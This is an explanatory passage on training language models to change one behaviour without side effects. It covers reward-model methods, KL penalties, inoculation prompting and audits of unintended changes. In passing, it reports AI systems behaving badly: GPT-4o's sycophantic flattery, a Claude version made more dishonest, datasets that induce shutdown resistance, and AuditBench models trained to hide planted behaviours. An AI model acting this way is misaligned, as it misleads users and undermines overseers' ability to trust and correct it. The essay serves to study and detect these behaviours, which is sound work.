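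| Answers in the pair | Label | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words and 300 words, both with the caveat | Short one is better | Brevity earns reward |
| With and without the caveat, both 150 words | One with the caveat is better | Dropping a caveat loses reward |
| British and American spelling, otherwise identical | Tie | Spelling makes no difference |

Giving equal reward to different values of an attribute doesn't hold that attribute fixed. If the reward favors responses with fewer characters and doesn't penalize changes in spelling, the assistant will still drift towards American spelling, because "color" is shorter than "colour".

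### Making the pairs automatically

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model write the pairs. Their method, Crome, is meant for reward models that favour long or neatly formatted answers because the preferred answers in their training data happened to be long or neat. It has five steps:

1. *Name the attributes that matter.* A model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with two answers and lists five attributes that determine quality.
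2. *Change one at a time.* The same model improves one attribute of the answer people rejected, or worsens one attribute of the answer they preferred, with instructions to leave the rest alone. The better version gets the label.
3. *Add ties.* Two answers to one question go with an unrelated question. Two answers about global warming are equally useless to somebody who asked for a cake recipe, so their length and formatting should earn nothing.
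4. *Filter.* Only pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong stay in.
5. *Train* on the original and new pairs together, about 3.5 times as many as the original 60,000.

Training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) × Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a winner, and Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second covers ties, where Δ is the difference between the two scores, and λ is 1 in the experiments. A tied pair contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. (The paper prints the opposite sign before the tie term, which would push tied scores apart, but its description makes the intention clear.)

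The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. All three started from Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs, using answers to other questions.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench (the same questions, paraphrased or with irrelevant text added) | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
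| Unseen pairs from the original data | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome's gains are largest where superficial features mislead, but in one set-up it scored 3.3 points below RRM on difficult chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 32 answers to each prompt in a safety test. Attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 42.1% with the ordinary reward model. The rate of refusing harmless requests was nearly the same, at 6.0% with Crome and 5.8% with the ordinary model.

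Crome needs a list of relevant attributes, which depends on the question, but not a list of irrelevant ones. The paper's standard examples of irrelevant attributes are length and formatting, yet when a question asked for a table of causes of global warming, the model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as relevant. For the assistant, the list has to include length, expert tone, disclosure and refusals. An attribute the model leaves off gets no pairs of its own.

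### Combinations missing from the data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, borrow five assumptions from research on cause and effect to explain when a reward model can predict preferences between answers nobody has compared:

- *Consistency:* the recorded choice is the one the person would make if shown that pair.
- *Unconfoundedness:* which pairs people judge is unrelated to what they prefer. This fails if medical experts ask technical questions and also like technical answers.
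- *Positivity:* every prompt and pair of answers had some chance of appearing in the data.
- *Latent sufficiency:* preferences depend on the text only through a limited set of features.
- *Latent positivity:* every combination of those features had some chance of appearing.

No dataset can satisfy positivity for whole texts, so the last two assumptions replace it. The training data must then include examples of every combination of features, rather than every text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that some combinations are naturally scarce, such as answers that are both complete and succinct.

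The short, fully hedged answer is scarce for the same reason. Suppose users have the preferences in the assistant's first net, where they want many caveats in short answers and few in long ones. The data contain every combination except short answers with many caveats:

| Answer | Users' score | In the data? | Score from adding separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, few caveats | 0 | yes | 0 |
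| Long, many caveats | −1 | yes | −1 |
| Short, few caveats | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Short, many caveats | 2 | no | 0 |

From the first three rows, a simple reward model learns that brevity adds a point and extra caveats subtract one. It scores the missing answer 0, so an assistant trained on this reward drops the caveats from its short answers, the opposite of what users want. A more flexible reward model could give the combination its own term, but any value for that term would fit the data equally well.

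Even when some training examples separate two attributes, having too few of them can make a reward model less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback, which Srivastava and colleagues also used, and varied the correlation between truthfulness and following instructions, which is naturally 0.63 in that data. They tested the reward models on answers where the two were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation, 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% with 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so most of the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary test.

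A second experiment used data from two groups of people, one judging for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, every reward model scored just under 55% at predicting one group's preferences on the other group's prompts. A developer would have the same trouble predicting nurses' preferences on coding questions if nurses asked only about doses and programmers only about code.

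These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several sources can sometimes make up for a gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mainly advise creating the missing combinations deliberately. Rewriting can supply short answers with many caveats, but someone still has to ask users about those answers. Crome assigns its labels automatically because it assumes that improving a listed attribute always makes the answer better, which isn't true of caveats here.

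### Rewriters that change too much

The main objection to these methods is that a language model makes the pairs. If that model can't change length without changing tone, its pairs won't isolate length.

In Srivastava and colleagues' own example, Gemini made an answer about global warming less clear by deleting the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, so the two versions also differ in completeness and length. To make the answer less concise, Gemini added repetition, but also a new explanation about infrared radiation. A reward model could learn from the second pair to penalise explanations.

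The paper acknowledges that edits to relevant attributes can also change irrelevant ones. Its tie pairs partly correct for this by showing the same edited answers under an unrelated question, but they can't correct for an explanation that matters to the original question. The paper also proves that the error depends only weakly on the number of irrelevant attributes, but the theorem assumes that the edits never change any of them.

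In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models change only what someone asks for. They used formulas to score texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, then requested changes in three of the four. They calculated side effects by dividing off-target movement by total movement. If a rewrite moves three units in the requested direction and four units at right angles to it, the total movement is five units and the side-effect score is 0.8.

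The best model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.72. Telling a smaller Llama model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem, and side effects stayed severe under every prompt tried. The models also followed familiar correlations between attributes. For example, Llama 3.3 did worse when asked to make a text harder to read and less formal than when asked to make it harder and more formal. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

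Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for bad rewrites by rewriting twice. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to change the first letter and nothing else. GPT-4o fixed the typos too. For one review, a reward model gave these scores:

- Original, starting with a vowel, with typos: −7.6
- Rewrite, starting with a consonant, typos fixed: −5.6
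- Rewrite of the rewrite, starting with a vowel again, typos still fixed: −5.6

Comparing the first two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the last two gives the right answer, zero, because both have been through the rewriter. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more biased. On real reward models, their method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did.

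The correction assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the target attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for the assistant. If the rewriter removes caveats whenever it shortens a response and adds them whenever it lengthens one, the second rewrite restores the caveats the first removed, so their effect on the score doesn't cancel out.

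In another check, from *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one model writes an artificial pair and a different model judges it twice, once with the answers in each order. The pair stays only if both verdicts match the intended label. This catches wrong labels, but a correctly labeled pair can still differ in several attributes instead of one.

### Rewarding the change and the rest together

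Chang and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could produce better rewrites. They had it write up to 128 versions of each text and kept the one closest to the request. This reduced side effects, so the model could produce better rewrites but rarely did. Reinforcement learning can make such rewrites more common by rewarding the best of the model's own outputs.

They tried this with reading difficulty and formality, asking for one to change and the other to stay the same. In the first column below, a perfect rewrite scores 0 and an exact copy of the original text scores 1.

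| Reward used in training | Error in the requested change | Off-target share of movement |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Requested change only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| No side effects only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Rewarding only the requested change more than doubled the side effects. When the reward covered only the absence of side effects, the model did worse on the requested change than if it had copied the text. Rewarding both made the requested change far more accurate and left side effects at about the same level as before training. That earlier level is misleadingly low, because the untrained model copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases.

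The reward covered two attributes, and the trained model also changed others. A standard measure of word overlap with the original text fell from 0.86 to 0.53. That could be a serious side effect for a user who wanted the text made easier to read but otherwise unchanged.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers usually add a penalty that doesn't need a list of attributes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the policy π that maximises

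expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model and β is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts. For each prompt it is the sum over possible answers y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The best policy has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer.

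Under the formula, if two answers to a prompt earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This is the sense in which the penalty keeps everything else fixed. For example, when the reward depends only on length, training changes how often each length occurs but not the mix of tones and caveats among answers of a given length.

That isn't what the users asked for. Suppose that, on a question where the assistant should disclose uncertainty, 20% of its answers are short and 80% are long. It discloses uncertainty in 20% of the short answers and 70% of the long ones, or 60% overall. If training makes 90% of its answers short, disclosure falls to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%, because the penalty preserves how the old model wrote short answers, which usually left out the uncertainty.

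It also counts changes in probability, whatever their consequences. Consider two changes in how the assistant answers a question about a drug dose:

| Change | Before | After | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Sure" instead of "Of course" | 50% | 90% | 0.37 |
| Gives ten times the correct dose | 0.01% | 1% | 0.036 |

The dangerous error becomes a hundred times as common, yet its penalty is only a tenth of the penalty for changing the greeting. With β at 0.1, any answer that scores 0.46 more than another becomes about 100 times as likely relative to it, whether they differ by a comma or by a zero in the dose.

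A developer can't rely on a low average divergence to rule out drastic changes on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 calls for a particular drug warning, and the assistant goes from including it 99% of the time to 1%. The divergence on that prompt is 4.5, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average. The reward on that prompt is diluted by the same factor, so its rarity doesn't change which policy is best.

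An impact penalty has the same form, but it measures effects on the world. In the earlier vase example, attainable utility preservation penalised breaking the vase eight times as heavily as going round it. If the original robot broke the vase on half its trips, the divergence penalty is 0.69 whether the retrained robot always breaks the vase or always goes round it. But the divergence penalty doesn't require the developer to simulate the future or choose a default action, since the old model can answer the same prompts.

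Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, include the penalty only indirectly. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and its formula assumes that the final policy has the form above. Raheja and Pochhi point out that nothing enforces that form during training, which helps explain why the method overfits more easily.

### Learning one trait and not another

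Sometimes the developer has only flawed data, such as thousands of good short answers that mostly omit uncertainty. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) deal with this by asking for the unwanted trait during training. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". Without the prompt, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

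They argue that the prompt already makes Spanish likely, so the examples put little pressure on the model to change its general choice of language. The capitals are still unlikely, so the model learns those. For the assistant, the training prompt might be "You never mention uncertainty". A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, suggests testing several prompts and using the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly.

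The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used. The models still learned the narrow task and did not do significantly worse on general tests. As a side effect, asking for Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, though this didn't happen with a smaller model.

The more serious failure is that the trait can come back. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), ordinary training led to misaligned answers 11% of the time. Inoculation reduced this to 2% with no system prompt, but some prompts raised it to 13%. With a different inoculation prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when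 their activations are closer to those of the training prompt.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tried to contain the trait by linking it to an invented word. The 2026 paper reports that negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought out the misaligned behaviour. An assistant trained with "You never mention uncertainty" might therefore omit caveats when a hospital's system prompt says "Never leave out uncertainty".

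Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data with both the wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

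Training with the adapters works even for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher the model didn't know, and the developer wanted the model to learn only the French. Models trained with the adapters learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting didn't stop models from learning it.

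Riché and colleagues compared several methods on nine such tasks:

| Method | What happens during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt asks for the unwanted trait | Good average trade-off, but many prompts bring the trait back |
| Preventative steering | A steering direction adds the unwanted trait | Good average trade-off |
| Concept ablation | The unwanted concept is missing from the model's activations | Worse average trade-off than the two above |
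| Divergence penalty on unrelated prompts | The model must answer these as before | Worst overall |
| Inoculation adapter | Extra weights supply the unwanted trait | Strong suppression, but the model learns less of the wanted trait |

The divergence penalty did badly because it doesn't distinguish between the two traits. If users want short answers to everything, a penalty that discourages changes to the answers on unrelated prompts also keeps those answers long. Two variants of the adapter retained more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The averages are uncertain enough that the adapters' advantage could be small.

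Riché and colleagues found no triggers added by the basic adapter in three set-ups where inoculation prompting left triggers behind. An automated search also found none, which they call weak evidence. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect, so the basic adapter's benefit comes from what it has learned.

Concept ablation is related to the more general idea of restricting an edit to directions that leave other inputs unaffected. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adding a matrix E to W changes nothing for any x with Ex = 0. A developer can protect many inputs this way, but each independent one further limits the edit, and if they cover every direction in the layer, E must be zero. Concept ablation instead restricts the activations, removing the directions that represent the unwanted concept so that training can't use them. It depends on finding the right directions,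 and Hahm and colleagues' coupled behaviours survived a similar removal during steering.

Training on a model's own answers can target the leftover triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) collects an inoculated model's answers without the system prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Those answers already have the model's usual style and content, so the training requires little change beyond ignoring the prompt. But they also lack whatever the model has already lost. If the inoculated assistant leaves out drug warnings in its ordinary answers, this training teaches it to leave them out when the prompt is present too.

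## Testing whether everything else stayed the same

Even careful training can change something outside the training objective, so an assistant trained to give shorter answers needs testing before release. Length is easy to test because the developer knows what to count, but no finite list covers "everything else". A fixed set of benchmarks covers only the attributes somebody thought of, and good results on those are weak evidence about the rest.

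### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The new version turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

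OpenAI's update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

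The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the few users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

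The user trial was also poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, to judge its trials, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good for people.

OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but the next update may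 change a behaviour they don't cover.

### Letting the answers suggest the tests

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, start from the answers instead of a list of attributes. Their method has five steps:

1. *Match the prompts.* The old and new models answer the same prompts, sorted into groups by topic.
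2. *Propose a difference.* For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ.
3. *Test it blind.* A cheaper model reads the description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 hasn't seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model. It repeats this for many answers.
4. *Correct for the number of tests.* A description counts as confirmed only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, allowing for how many descriptions there are.
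5. *Summarise.* GPT-5 sorts the confirmed descriptions into themes.

The strength of a description is the probability that a random answer from the old model scores higher than a random answer from the new one. A useless description gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Pope and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had planted. They told a model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism or an interest in music, then compared it with the ordinary model on prompts about 35 other traits. They ran this test four times for each of 36 traits. Every run produced at least one confirmed description that identified the planted trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced one. The share was 87% for belief in Confucianism but only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to express it.

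They then examined three real changes. *Reasoning distillation* trained Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A *knowledge edit* altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B by changing its weights directly. *Unlearning* trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions they confirmed, averaged over three runs:

| Change | Prompts about personality and values (135 descriptions) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) | Answers judged per description |
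|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 | 120 |
| Knowledge edit | 41 | 37 | 13 | 200 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 400 |

A test that judges more answers can confirm smaller differences, so the rows aren't directly comparable. On the personality prompts, distillation has the most confirmed differences even though its test is the least sensitive, and unlearning has none even though its test is the most sensitive.

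The knowledge edit is the closest of the three to "change this, keep everything else". One of the ten edits made the model say that a man called Abel Seyler died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model gave the new facts with 98% accuracy, and a standard yes-or-no test of personality traits showed almost no change. But in longer answers the model drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. The yes-or-no test missed these changes because it measures only how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No".

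Distillation had some welcome side effects. The distilled model more often rejected harm and supported human supervision, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained its own model heavily on human feedback.

The unlearning result depends on the prompts. The new model seemed unchanged on prompts about personality and values, but it more often left blanks or gave vague or incorrect answers when completing sentences about people and other subjects. The effect was mild, with no description stronger than 0.644. The method therefore still requires a developer to list prompts, though not attributes. Prompts are easier to list because the developer can collect users' questions without guessing what will go wrong in the answers.

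A confirmed description can still be wrong in some details. The description "shorter answers with fewer caveats" could pass even if the part about caveats were wrong, because length alone is enough to tell the two assistants apart. The developer would have to test the caveats separately, ideally on answers of similar length. Pope and colleagues also cut answers off at 112 tokens, or roughly 80 words, so a warning at the end of a 300-word answer would never appear. The number of confirmed descriptions also depends on the judge. For the knowledge edit, the average fell from 29 to 14 when a Gemini model replaced Qwen. At about nine cents per description, a developer can afford to repeat the audit with different judges and longer answers.

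### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose the developer tests the new assistant on the 67 behaviours in Ong and colleagues' list and counts a change as real if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. Even if the two versions behave identically, the developer should expect 67 × 0.05, or about three, false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%.

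Pope and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to deal with this. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/67, the second with 0.05 × 2/67, and so on. The developer then finds the last p-value below its threshold and reports that change and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02. Their thresholds are about 0.0007, 0.0015, 0.0022 and 0.0030, so the developer reports three changes, provided no later p-value meets its threshold. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the reported changes are false alarms on average.

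The correction also makes real changes easier to miss. Pope and colleagues roughly calculate that the first confirmed description out of 135 needs a strength of about 0.68 if the judge reads 120 answers, and about 0.60 if it reads 400. When a missed change could hurt someone, it makes sense to treat the uncorrected results as leads and test them again on new prompts.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that nothing changed. Suppose the old assistant disclosed uncertainty on 60% of 200 prompts, and the new one does so on 55% of another 200. The p-value is about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 5, so the data are also compatible with a loss users would hate. The blank entries in Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix have the same limitation. Their design can reliably detect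 only side effects of at least 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a pair of behaviours with no significant effect may still have a smaller one.

To show that an attribute has stayed nearly the same, the developer should set the largest acceptable change in advance, called the *margin*, and test whether the real change is smaller. If disclosure may fall by at most 5 points, the new version passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change is above −5. A version whose disclosure had really fallen by 5 points would then have a 5% chance of passing. Users disagree about whether more or fewer refusals are better, so for refusals the whole interval has to be within the margin in both directions. Statisticians call this the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which D. J. Schuirmann analysed in 1987 as a way to show that two drug products are equivalent.

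Such tests need many prompts. The table gives the number for each version if the developer wants an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed:

| Attribute | Present value | Acceptable change | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tone | 80% | Down by less than 5 points | about 800 |
| Disclosure | 60% | Down by less than 5 points | about 1,200 |
| Refusals | 2% | Less than 1 point either way | about 3,400 |

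Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because differences between prompts no longer affect the comparison. The developer has to set the margins before seeing the results, because afterward it is tempting to choose margins that the new version meets.

If a release requires all 67 behaviours to stay within their margins, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because one false pass isn't enough to release a bad version. But a good version will almost certainly fail at least one test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 67 is about three in ten million. Raising that chance to 80% requires a pass rate of about 99.7% on each test, which for an attribute like disclosure takes about 3,600 prompts instead of 1,200.

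Rare but important questions, such as those about drug doses, need a test of their own. If the new assistant answers 300 randomly chosen dose questions without omitting a necessary warning, the developer can be 95% confident that it omits one in fewer than 1% of its answers to such questions. If it omits even one warning in the test, the developer would need to test more questions before drawing that conclusion.

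### Forecasting side effects before the change

Measuring all these side effects takes a lot of computing, so a forecast of where to look would be useful. Ong and colleagues can make one from fewer than about 2,100 ordinary answers per model, under 2% of the number their matrix required. From these answers they learn two things. One is a *probe* for each behaviour, a weighted sum of activations that estimates how strongly an answer shows it. The other is a map W, which predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering happens. If v is the steering direction for behaviour A and r is the probe for behaviour B, then

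forecast effect of A on B = (Wv) · r

In the earlier example with two activations, thoroughness was x − 0.4y and disclosure was 0.5x + y. Suppose W leaves the activations unchanged. Steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), and the probe for disclosure is (0.5, 1), so the forecast is +0.5. Steering towards disclosure adds (0, 1), and the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.4), so the forecast is −0.4. Both forecasts match the side effects in that example.

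Among the tenth of side effects with the strongest forecasts, Ong and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The method is worse at predicting which effects will be large. Behaviours that are sensitive to one kind of steering tend to be sensitive to others, so ranking them by average sensitivity predicts large effects better, though that requires measurements from earlier steering. The forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to justify skipping a test.

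For fine-tuning, the developer has training data instead of a steering direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, turn the data into something similar by averaging the activations that the training examples produce in the original model. They add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. They tried this on datasets that contained no visible reference to pandas, New York and other targets but could still change how often the model named them as favourites. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each target:

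| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. It predicted the right direction for three targets but badly underestimated the change for Reagan. It also predicted that the preference for New York would rise, when it nearly vanished. Training on ordinary data nearly eliminated that preference too, so the cause may have been fine-tuning in general rather than anything particular to the dataset. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so a developer who has to choose one in advance may get worse forecasts. The developer also still has to think of what to ask about, such as pandas.

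Another option is to have a language model read the fine-tuning data and predict its effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests this with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure. It performs well above chance without running that model.

The task is much harder when the data look harmless. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for datasets that resemble ordinary training material but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They found 6,575, typically with about 150 examples each. One contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated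 apologies. The search used a very small model, but 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models tested.

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets cause several of these behaviours, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and the best language model 86%. The 86% somewhat overstates the model's skill, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets also caused. The model picked the intended behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.

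Because Ye and colleagues went looking for surprising datasets, their collection doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. Many of the effects are also modest, and some disappear when the model is trained again. But they cite a case from practice, in which training data on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left out that part of the training, which also covered robustness against adversarial agents, when it made the next version. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that version's safety report, found that honesty had improved but resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions in material the model reads) had declined. According to the review, the missing training probably caused this decline, which would make it a side effect of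 fixing the dishonesty.

### Asking the model what changed

A developer could also ask the new model how it differs from the old one. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this on 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, most not made with safety in mind. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Then they asked each model whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in each category.

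Without extra training, the models did worse than random guessing. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained an *introspection adapter*, which learns from many fine-tuned models to describe the measured changes. Their version processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately. The table shows its accuracy on fine-tuned models that weren't used in its training. "Most common answer" means always giving the most frequent answer in the training data, and the probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

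| Models tested | Categories | No adapter | Most common answer | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen3-14B | Seen in training | 12.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Based on Qwen3-14B | New | 22.3% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Based on Gemma-3-12B | Seen in training | 29.4% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Based on Gemma-3-12B | New | 31.8% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

The adapter's advantage over giving the most common answer is modest, and it nearly disappears for Gemma in new categories. New categories matter most here because an unexpected side effect is likely to be of a kind nobody trained the adapter to report. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the adapter can also describe a change in words, which the probe can't. Those descriptions were consistently better than those from models without an adapter, though they also got worse in new categories.

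A model may also have learned not to mention a change. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Using conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The most helpful extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58%.

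An accidental side effect should be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. But Sheshadri and colleagues' agent worked from the premise that every model had something wrong with it. The developer of the shorter assistant doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so they have no obvious point to stop looking.
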